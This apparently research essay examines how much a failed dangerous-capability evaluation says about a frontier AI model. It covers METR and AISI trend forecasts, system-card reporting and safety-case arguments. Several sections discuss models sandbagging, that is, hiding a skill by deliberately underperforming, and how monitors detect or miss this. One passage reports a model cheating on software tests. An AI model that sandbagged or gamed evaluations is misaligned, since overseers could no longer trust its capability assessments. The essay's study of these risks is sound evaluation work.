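A bias that grows from one model to the next distorts the slope of the trend as well as its level. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A 60% steeper trend shortens a four-month doubling time to 2.5 months. In the example, that change alone would raise the forecast from 8 hours to 12 and the prior from 16% to 34%, even if the last model's horizon really was 4 hours.

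### What current trends imply

The doubling time depends heavily on the period and the tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated its trend in January after enlarging its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The table applies METR's results, and AISI's for hacking, to the same example of a 4-hour model, a successor four months later, a 16-hour threshold and an error of one doubling.

| Trend | Doubling time | Prior |
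|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks since 2019 | 196 days | 8% |
| METR, software tasks since 2023 | 131 days | 14% |
| METR, software tasks since 2024 | 89 days | 27% |
| AISI, hacking tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 7% |
| AISI, hacking tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 13% |

Switching to the new task suite shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. It also lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Many of the task lengths are also uncertain, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

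Leaving out any single model kept AISI's February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate didn't depend much on any one of them. This check can't show whether later models will follow the same trend, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

Forecasters who knew METR's data well were also too cautious. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest software horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. According to her post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have accelerated. A month later she wrote that her software forecasts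 "already feel much too conservative". METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. Measured in doublings, that was apparently more than half of the increase she had predicted for the whole year.

The public record may also lag behind what developers have built. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

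If the example's four-month doubling time came from the slower period, doubling the pace would raise the prior from 16% to 50%, and METR's range would put it between 24% and 84%. A trend fitted to 2026 models already includes some of the acceleration, so an evaluator should not apply the full factor to it. METR also measured the pace on a general capability index, which may not translate directly into horizons. Still, a developer can use results from its own unreleased models, so it should be able to set a better prior than an outsider.

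### How wide the forecast error should be

An error of one doubling may be too small, because the last model's horizon is itself uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings. If the successor's departure from the trend adds an independent error of one doubling, the combined error is about 1.4 doublings and the prior in the example rises to 24%. Fitting the line to many models reduces the effect of any one bad measurement, but not the effect of errors shared by all the measurements.

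Measurement is especially poor around the 16-hour threshold in the example. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks last that long, and that METR's estimate for Sol ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending on how it treats cheating. That range spans at least 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at the rate in the example. METR does not consider any of these figures a reliable measure of Sol's ability.

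Some errors make horizons look too long. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for uncertainty in task lengths could shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A 30% reduction is about half a doubling, and in the example it would lower the prior from 16% to 6%.

A wider error raises the prior when the threshold is above the forecast and lowers it when the threshold is below. The table compares three normal distributions to a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but makes extreme errors more likely. The last column corrects for the sevenfold bias.

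| Forecast error | Forecast 8 hours, threshold 16 | Forecast 8 hours, threshold 64 | Forecast 56 hours, threshold 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, half a doubling | 2% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| Normal, one doubling | 16% | 0.1% | 96% |
| Normal, two doublings | 31% | 7% | 82% |
| Student's t, scale of one doubling | 20% | 3% | 92% |

Assuming fat-tailed forecast errors hardly changes the prior when the threshold is close to the forecast, but it raises the prior for the 64-hour threshold about twentyfold. Evaluators usually have data on too few past models to tell which error distribution is right, so a very low prior for a distant threshold depends mostly on which one they assume.

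### From general scores to a particular skill

Evaluators often have no past results on the dangerous task itself, but they can try to predict a model's performance on it from general benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) summarises the results of about 100 public models on many benchmarks with a few underlying measures, then fits S-shaped curves relating those measures to performance on particular tasks. This method could predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents from simpler, non-agentic tests.

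*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 models by predicting results that were already known. It then used a model's release date to predict a general rating, and that rating to predict a benchmark score. For the start of 2026, it forecast that agents would solve 54% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 87% with the best available elicitation. Because these forecasts differ by 33 points, a prior has to specify how much elicitation it assumes. The paper also warned that its forecasts could be too low because they left out gains from letting models compute for longer.

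Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that in METR's data, about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a more recent general index, corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. He uses this rule of thumb to predict horizons, then compares them with data on how AI performs in daily work at Google and OpenAI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The predicted horizons were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

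A prior from benchmark trends can therefore be much too high as well as too low. A 33-fold overestimate is about five doublings, enough to reduce the 16% prior to almost nothing if the dangerous task resembles everyday research at OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows the work can finish it much faster than METR's contractors, whose times are used to measure task length. Naam puts that difference at up to tenfold, which still leaves a substantial gap. A self-contained attack whose success is easy to check may be closer to METR's tasks than to everyday research. An evaluator who sees a 25% chance that the dangerous task resembles the messier everyday research should lower the prior from 16% to about 12%.

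In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its sample of human workers is small and biased. In a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), one of METR's main authors responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that errors in human times barely affect the doubling time, because the tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths. This defends the slope well but helps less with a danger threshold, since the prior also depends on how far the latest model is from that threshold. According to the same note, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, so a software trend could badly mislead someone assessing an attack that requires operating a graphical interface.

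### Whether capabilities appear abruptly

A scaling trend is little use as a prior if a dangerous skill can appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance while larger ones did well, and argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of the jumps came from how the tasks were scored. When a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, the score can jump even if the model has been improving smoothly on each part of the answer.

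An attack with 30 steps, each of which must succeed, shows how this happens. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of completing it is the reliability per step raised to the 30th power:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing the attack | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 4% | 35% |
| 95% | 21% | 91% |
| 98% | 55% | over 99% |

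An evaluator who recorded only completed attacks would see ten failures from the 80% model and probably at least one success from the 95% model, with little warning in between. Recording the reliability of each step would have shown steady progress, which is a good reason to build the trend from partial results, such as the average number of steps that AISI recorded in its simulated corporate network.

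However, smooth progress on a general measure is not enough to predict when a particular skill will arrive. In 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well its base models predict text and proposed it as a shared way to track progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. As Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the measure hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. By METR's estimates, the horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours over that period. Zvi attributes most of OpenAI's progress in those years to later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, which the measure leaves out.

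Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is convincing when the task has measurable parts that improve together. It is weaker when one missing skill blocks everything else, or when a new training method changes the relationship between general and specific abilities. An evaluator can include the possibility of an unpredictable jump in the prior. If there is a 10% chance of a jump that would carry the model past the threshold, the prior must be at least 10%, even if the trend predicts that the model is far below the threshold.

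### Departures from the trend

A surprisingly poor result could also be a sign of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Josh Clymer, who wrote the Redwood Research post on elicitation, suggests that a model's performance might fall noticeably below earlier scaling trends when it starts sandbagging. He thinks a model would struggle to keep its deliberate failures on a smooth curve, especially in the earliest cases. Sandbagging on only a few tasks would produce an odd pattern of strengths and weaknesses, while sandbagging on many would make it more likely that training removes the habit.

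A shortfall from the forecast is stronger evidence of sandbagging when the capability was more predictable. Suppose the prior probability of sandbagging is 1%, and a sandbagging model would fall at least two doublings short of the forecast half the time. If the forecast error is one doubling, an honest model would fall that far short only 2.3% of the time, so seeing such a shortfall raises the probability of sandbagging to 18%. If the error is two doublings, an honest model would fall that far short 16% of the time, and the probability rises only to 3%.

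Clymer accepts that many capabilities may be unpredictable by default, so that departures from the trend provide little evidence that a model is hiding a capability. For example, he has no idea what to expect of a model's ability to manipulate its own internal signals to fool a detector. Progress is also uneven on ordinary tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A drop on one task is therefore weak evidence of hiding, but a drop across a whole group of related tasks would be harder to explain innocently.

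An evaluator who sees a large shortfall should first check for a broken tool or a tight budget, because a surprising failure is also evidence that the test is faulty. Finding no shortfall is reassuring only if the earlier models performed honestly. If several generations had underperformed by a similar amount, their results would form a smooth but misleading trend, and the newest model would fit it.

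### Why a null result expires

A null result on one model becomes less relevant with each new release. Suppose the model with the 8-hour forecast fails a perfect test for a 16-hour horizon, so that it is certainly below the threshold. If each new model adds one doubling on average, with an independent error of one doubling, the probabilities for the models that follow are:

| Model | Probability without the test | Probability after the null result |
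|---|---|---|
| The tested model | 16% | 0% |
| Successor four months later | 50% | 42% |
| Successor eight months later | 72% | 67% |

Even a perfect test of one model lowers the probability for the next by only eight percentage points. The first model may have been just below the threshold, so a small improvement could be enough for its successor to cross it. Using the first model's 0% as the prior for its successor would be a serious mistake, and so would using a low posterior from a weaker test.

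A tested model's measured horizon is more useful for setting the next model's prior than the fact that it failed. If the tested model's horizon was 2 hours, the forecast for the next one is 4 hours and its prior is 2%. If it was 12 hours, the forecast is 24 hours and the prior is 72%. Readers couldn't see this difference if evaluators reported only that both tested models failed at 16 hours. Evaluators who publish partial scores therefore help set the prior for untested models.

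A null result can become outdated even if the model's name stays the same, as the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview showed. AISI concluded that its estimates of what frontier models can do can change with later versions of the same model.

A null result can become outdated even if the model never changes, when the claim is about what someone could do with the model on a fixed budget. When the price per token halves, the same budget buys a run twice as long. Better scaffolds and fine-tuning methods have a similar effect. Clymer recommends re-running evaluations periodically as these methods improve. This works while the developer keeps the model on secure servers and can restrict access if a new test elicits the capability. Once the weights are public, a later test can reveal that the old null result is outdated, but the developer cannot withdraw the model.

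## What published reports of negative results leave out

Most of what outsiders know about a model's dangerous capabilities comes from its system card, which the developer publishes with the model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. To get a likelihood ratio from a negative finding, a reader needs to know the capability claim, the number of attempts, the budget, the elicitation methods, and how often the procedure detects models that have the capability. It also helps to know how the developer checked for false positives and what result would have led to the opposite verdict.

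### From test results to a verdict

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for failing to explain how their results supported their conclusions. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which implies that they could not yet do so. Its evidence was four biology tests. OpenAI's o3 model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. These results look more like evidence that o3 had the capability than that it lacked it, and OpenAI didn't explain why it concluded otherwise.

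DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological capabilities and gave results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought that even a stronger model would be safe. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds, mostly without explaining what the thresholds meant. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but as Stein-Perlman points out, a weaker model can still be dangerous.

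A reader who doesn't know the pass mark can't estimate how often a model with the dangerous capability would fall short of it. OpenAI claimed its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not state what score would have been sufficient.

Stein-Perlman also found signs of poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6, which exceeds Anthropic's score for the same model by ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several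 attempts.

He describes these examples as cherry-picked, because developers publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that developers' tests can have low sensitivity, but not how often they do. One reader of his post defended the high pass marks, arguing that a high score may not mean much in practice because benchmarks don't test long-term memory or continual learning. In effect, the reader is claiming that models without the dangerous capability often pass the tests. That may be true, but a developer who relies on it should give evidence.

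### A negative verdict from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, addresses some of these complaints by reporting the number of attempts, the budgets and human scores for comparison. Its main negative finding on weapons is that Opus 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.

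Anthropic used two automated tests for this threshold. In one, the model designed RNA sequences and predicted their measured function. In the other, it predicted which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. Anthropic also described a small experiment in which models planned a protein-design campaign without human help. The RNA test and the campaign compare as follows:

| | RNA test | Protein-design campaign |
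|---|---|---|
| Attempts by Opus 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Budget per attempt | 2 hours of tool use, 1 million tokens | 24 hours, $10,000 |
| Version of Opus 5 | Best score from several snapshots | An early snapshot |
| Comparison | 57 human specialists | One run by Claude Mythos 5 |
| Result | Average above the 75th percentile of the specialists | Neither attempt delivered the 30 designs requested |

Opus 5 also exceeded Anthropic's benchmark on the virus test. Anthropic describes success on each automated test as "necessary but insufficient" for the kind of skill it is meant to indicate. Such a test is useful mainly when a model fails it. Suppose 95% of models past the CB-2 threshold would pass, and so would 60% of models below it. A failure would lower a 20% prior to 3%, but a pass would raise it only to 28%. Opus 5's passes on the automated tests are therefore weak evidence that it is above the threshold.

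The negative conclusion therefore depends on other evidence. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5, largely because Opus 5 tended to get stuck checking its own work. In the protein campaign, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs after abandoning part of the goal, and the other delivered no designs and produced no output for the last eight hours.

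Mythos 5's success shows that the task was possible with the tools provided, but it is a limited positive control because Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 was also below CB-2. Completing the campaign therefore does not show that a model is past the threshold. Suppose a model past the threshold would complete such a campaign 80% of the time and a model below it 40% of the time. Two independent failures would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.2² / 0.6², or 0.11, and would lower a 20% prior to 3%. If there is a 30% chance that the early snapshot had a fault that would make any model fail both times, the ratio is 0.59 and the posterior is 13%. These rates are guesses, because Anthropic has not run the experiment at scale.

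The experiment also tested Opus 5 working alone, while the threshold concerns a well-resourced team using it. Such a team would probably notice that the model had gone silent and tell it to stop checking its work. The failures are therefore much better evidence that Opus 5 cannot run a campaign alone than that it could not replace a specialist on a team.

If Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 in the relevant ways, it is no more likely to be past the threshold. But that is reassuring only to the extent that the evidence about Mythos 5 is, so a reader who wants to check the verdict on Opus 5 has to examine the evidence for the earlier verdict on Mythos 5. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts the inference from one model to the other but asks why Claude Fable 5, the general-access counterpart of Mythos 5, needs stricter biological safeguards if Opus 5 does not.

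Anthropic also ran a longer version of the RNA test that gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded attempts by an earlier model to learn from. Because this version changed both the budget and the information, comparing the two versions can't show how much the shorter limit held the model back. It would help if other developers ran the same tests, because one company's model could then serve as a control for another's procedure. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a virus-shell prediction test with the same name as Anthropic's.

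Developers also report checks for sandbagging. According to Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had a grader model look for sandbagging or refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. If a check like this finds nothing, the rule of three puts the rate of sandbagging the grader can recognise below about 0.3%, but it puts no limit on sandbagging the grader would miss. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without mentioning it in its reasoning, but Zvi doubts this will remain true of more capable models.

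OpenAI's system cards are shorter. Zvi writes in *GPT 5.5* that he is not confident OpenAI's tests would have detected new dangerous capabilities in that model. He still considered it unlikely to pose large new risks, but his low estimate came from his prior, based on his general impression of the model and people's reactions to it, rather than from the null results.

### What a report should contain

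In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) checked nine disclosures by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the information a reader would need. She found that only one result gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None reported how strongly the outcomes of related prompts were correlated. She calls the review preliminary, and its documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so it does not show how developers report results now.

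Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for developers to complete for each category of harm. Many describe the sample, such as what counts as one trial, the number of trials and the number of harmful outputs. The most important fields for a likelihood ratio are the procedure's success rates on models with and without the elevated risk. She notes that laboratories routinely build the positive controls needed to measure the first rate but almost never report the rate. The second is harder to measure, but a developer who can't estimate it can state an upper limit, which gives a cautious figure for the strength of a null result.

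Kaur argues that a null result "cannot be weighed at all" without a measured rate on a positive control. This is too strong, since a reader can use a range of plausible sensitivities, but the resulting range of posteriors may be too wide to settle a decision. Her template also has a field where the developer should list harms that are too rare for any practical number of failed attempts to rule out, and name the other evidence it relies on.

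A more widely discussed kind of remedy is a reporting standard, like those that medical journals use for clinical trials. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed one for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers how developers report evaluations, not whether the evaluations are good. Several of its items would help a reader estimate sensitivity:

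| What STREAM asks for | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Results that would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability | Shows what counts as a failure |
| Exact model version and active safeguards | Shows whether a refusal could have caused the failure |
| Elicitation techniques | Shows how hard the testers tried |
| Number of runs and uncertainty | Allows a calculation like those for repeated attempts |
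| Results under alternative test conditions | Shows whether a bigger budget or better tools would have helped |
| Conditions that would falsify the conclusion | Shows whether the verdict could have gone the other way |

The summary checklist has no item for the procedure's sensitivity, meaning how often it finds the capability in a model known to have it. It does have an item for human scores, which partly make up for this. If experts pass a test, we know that it can be passed, but not that the elicitation would bring out the same skill in a model. A developer could therefore complete every item without giving readers an estimate of sensitivity. Other items cover how long the developer had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreements about them, which would help a reader judge how carefully anyone looked for mistakes.

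### "Ruled out", "not observed" and "cannot rule out"

If a developer claims to have ruled out a capability, the posterior should be below some small limit the developer considers acceptable. "Not observed" means only that the model failed, so the posterior could be anywhere from almost zero to almost the prior. "Cannot rule out" implies that the posterior is above the acceptable limit but doesn't indicate how far above.

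The table gives posteriors for one possible reading of each phrase. It assumes no false positives in the first two rows.

| Verdict | Assumed evidence | Prior 20% | Prior 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | A failure with 95% sensitivity | 1% | 7% |
| Not observed | A failure with 20% to 80% sensitivity | 5% to 17% | 23% to 55% |
| Cannot rule out | Results one to three times as likely if the model is capable | 20% to 43% | 60% to 82% |

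Even a test with 95% sensitivity does not justify the words "ruled out" if the prior is 60% and the acceptable limit is 5%.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can, with little or no human guidance, find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI stressed that its assessment was preliminary and that it had not yet classified Astra as critical.

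Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that OpenAI could not rule out critical capability because Astra had performed strongly in early tests. A developer could say the same after an uninformative null result, but strong performance should raise a reader's estimate. The announcement, as reported, does not give the scores, the number of attempts or the budget, so a reader cannot calculate how much to raise it. If the prior were 20% and the results were three times as likely from a critical model as from a non-critical one, the posterior would be 43%. OpenAI could therefore have made the statement without thinking Astra was probably critical.

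OpenAI nevertheless paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The pause is reasonable if missing a capability would be much worse than taking an unnecessary precaution. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), it released the model under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. A developer who takes this approach needs strong evidence to relax its precautions, but not to adopt them.

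Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives a more confident verdict. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2. "Some uncertainty" could mean a 5% or a 30% chance of being wrong, and the two could call for different safeguards.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again gave a negative verdict on CB-2, partly because Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The two verdicts are not independent confirmation, because they could both be wrong if those weaknesses are not really disqualifying. For example, if there is a 20% chance that Mythos 5.1 is past the threshold, and Opus 5.5 would be past it in three-quarters of those cases, then the probability for Opus 5.5 is at least 15%.

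Two verdicts may also use different definitions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy since its previous risk report. A negative verdict under one version of the threshold may not hold under another.

### Arguing that a model is incapable

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, sets out how a developer could argue explicitly that a null result is good evidence. The template is an inability argument, which holds that a system could not cause the harm even without safeguards. It can be read as an attempt to show that a set of cyber tests has high sensitivity.

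The argument breaks the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into narrower claims that evidence can support. The developer first identifies the ways an attacker might use the model, then concentrates on the easiest ones that would do serious harm. For example, a person with some technical knowledge but no security training might use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. If the model cannot help with the easiest attacks, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.

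The developer then chooses proxy tasks, such as hacking challenges, and sets the pass mark by measuring how well people of different skill levels do on them. The claim is that the model can't raise the non-expert's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Finally, the developer tests the model and argues that neither poor elicitation nor sandbagging explains the failure.

How much elicitation testers need to do depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated one. For the most capable attackers, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning on a separate set of practice tasks until the model no longer fails for spurious reasons and further work brings little gain.

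At each stage, the template lists "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks on which the model does badly, and a government might have a private collection of vulnerabilities that makes its fine-tuning more effective than the evaluators'. One remedy is to set the pass mark low enough that a moderate improvement in elicitation would not make the model dangerous. The template does not include tests for entirely new kinds of attack and relies on monitoring after release instead. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur before the developer notices and responds.

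Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, though they recommend assigning probabilities in future work. Their argument depends on at least seven claims: that the developer considered the right attacks, chose representative tasks, set suitable pass marks, used suitable kinds of test, ran them without serious errors, elicited ordinary ability well, and was not fooled by sandbagging. By the same reasoning as for Barnett and Thiergart's three assumptions, if each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, the mean sensitivity is at most 70%. Each would need a probability of about 99.3% for the mean sensitivity to reach 95%.

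The template uses a qualitative standard of acceptable risk because its designers think current evidence cannot support a numerical one. That is a fair objection to a precise figure for the final risk, but rough probabilities for the premises would still show which one contributes most to the doubt, and so where more testing would help. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justifications are inadequate.

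### Reasons to withhold details

Reports omit some information for good reason. A successful prompt, a fine-tuning dataset or a worked biological task could help someone misuse a model. Publishing test questions can also let later models learn the answers in training and pass without having the skill. Anthropic withheld the sequences in its RNA and virus tests partly to prevent this.

These reasons apply much less to the numbers needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. An attacker learns little from knowing that testers made eight attempts with a million tokens each, or that their procedure detected 18 of 20 positive controls. There may be exceptions, such as a detailed breakdown that reveals which step of a biological process the model is best at. In that case, a developer could publish only the combined detection rate.

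McCaslin and colleagues recommend that when details are too sensitive to publish, developers share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The statement would be more useful if it included the reviewer's estimate of how likely the evaluation was to detect the capability if the model had it, because readers can't judge from approval alone how much weight to give the negative result.

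Readers also need to know what the outside body examined and how independent it was. METR (2026) disclosed that it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. It also disclosed that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR examined whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research and did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, so its findings provide almost no evidence about whether Anthropic was right about novel weapons.

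## Worked examples from prior to decision

Readers of a negative verdict can make their own estimate of the evaluation's sensitivity by breaking the evaluation into steps, all of which have to go right before it can detect a capable model. First, the proxy task must be necessary for the real one, so that any model that can do the real task can also do the proxy. Then the set-up has to work, the budget has to be large enough for success to be possible, and at least one of the n attempts has to succeed. The sensitivity is:

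s = P(proxy necessary) × P(set-up works) × P(budget suffices) × [1 − (1 − q)^n]

Each probability is conditional on the capability claim being true and the earlier steps having gone right, so multiplying the probabilities does not require the steps to be independent.

People often estimate the probability of each step separately, but multiplying those estimates can give the wrong answer if the steps are not independent. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a cyber safety case about how fast a developer could notice a new kind of attack and take its model offline. They assigned the three main claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these by the probabilities of four linking assumptions gave about 20%. They acknowledge that the claims are not independent, because the same team and budget might support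 all three. A more cautious method, the "sum of doubts", subtracts the doubt about each claim and assumption from 100%. It gives a lower bound however the claims depend on one another, but in this example the result was negative, so they rounded it up to zero.

The inputs in the three cases below are illustrative, and all three cases assume no false positives.

### Case 1: a long cyber task

An evaluator wants to know whether a criminal group with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt could use a model to take over a company's network. The prior is 50%. The evaluator tests the model on a realistic simulation of the same attack, so the proxy step gets 100%. The evaluator is 90% sure that the set-up works. But each run stops at a much smaller budget, and the evaluator thinks there is only a 30% chance that a capable model could finish within it. That is a reasonable guess for a long attack,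 since no model took over AISI's simulated corporate network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

If the budget is sufficient, each of five attempts has a 30% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. The sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.83 = 22%, and five failures lower the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to 44%.

All five attempts share the same budget, so their outcomes are not independent, and the sensitivity is 25%. Multiplying the two 30% figures to get a 9% chance per attempt, then treating the attempts as independent, would overstate the sensitivity as 38%.

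The steps also show that 81% of the evaluation's failures to detect a capable model would be due to too small a budget, 13% to a faulty set-up and 6% to bad luck. Tripling the number of attempts would therefore lower the posterior only from 44% to 42%. If the evaluator instead raised the budget until it had a 90% chance of being sufficient, the sensitivity would be 67% and the posterior 25%. Bad luck would then be the largest cause of failures, and extra attempts would help more.

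Partial results can improve these estimates. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) suggests breaking a task into smaller steps when current models can't complete it. The evaluator has reason to lower the 30% figure for the budget if the model was still making progress when its tokens ran out, and to raise it if the model got stuck early and repeated itself.

### Case 2: an easier proxy that the real task requires

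A null result can also be strong evidence if the proxy is an easier skill that the real task requires. Barnett and Thiergart remark that a model will probably be able to do basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor. Suppose an evaluator uses basic programming as the proxy, fine-tunes a small model on programming problems, and gives it a generous budget and many attempts, but the model still fails.

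The evaluator started with a 10% prior because similar models had been weak programmers. The evaluator could still be wrong that writing backdoors requires the proxy skill, or that fine-tuning would have brought that skill out. If each assumption has a 95% chance of being right, the sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90%, and the posterior is about 1.1%.

The low prior explains only part of this. The likelihood ratio is 0.0975, so the same failure would lower a 50% prior to 9%. In Case 1, the failures hardly changed the odds, even though the simulation was far more realistic than a set of programming problems. A realistic test can be less sensitive than a simple one if it is so hard that a capable model often fails it.

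The two 95% figures need support. An evaluator would need 59 detections in 59 independent positive controls to be 95% confident that fine-tuning works at least 95% of the time. Controls can't establish whether the proxy is necessary, so the evaluator also has to consider whether the model could reach the dangerous outcome without the tested skill, such as by copying a backdoor from elsewhere.

### Case 3: a model that might hide the skill

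Suppose that 20% of capable models would hide the skill, and that the evaluation would catch 10% of those. Even if it never misses a capable model that tries its best, the likelihood ratio is:

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.18

However good the test is on cooperative models, the ratio cannot fall below 0.18, so a failed attempt cannot lower a 50% prior below 15% or a 10% prior below 2%. If the evaluator in Case 2 were equally worried that the model was hiding the capability, the posterior there would be 2.8% instead of 1.1%, and most of that 2.8% would be the chance of concealment.

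The 10% detection rate is an assumption, because Taylor and colleagues, who ran the auditing game with locked models, had too few models to estimate the rate. They did find some methods more promising than others. Linear probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests where reading transcripts had not exposed it. But the probes also raised false alarms, partly because the other team had trained harmless models to have habits such as using double negatives.

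Training the model on the test's own tasks should catch more concealment, but a small set of tasks limits how much. The Redwood Research post on elicitation describes a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model hides its ability on only one task, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test half, so training may not have changed how the model behaves on it. A detection rate of 50% would lower the minimum likelihood ratio to 0.10.

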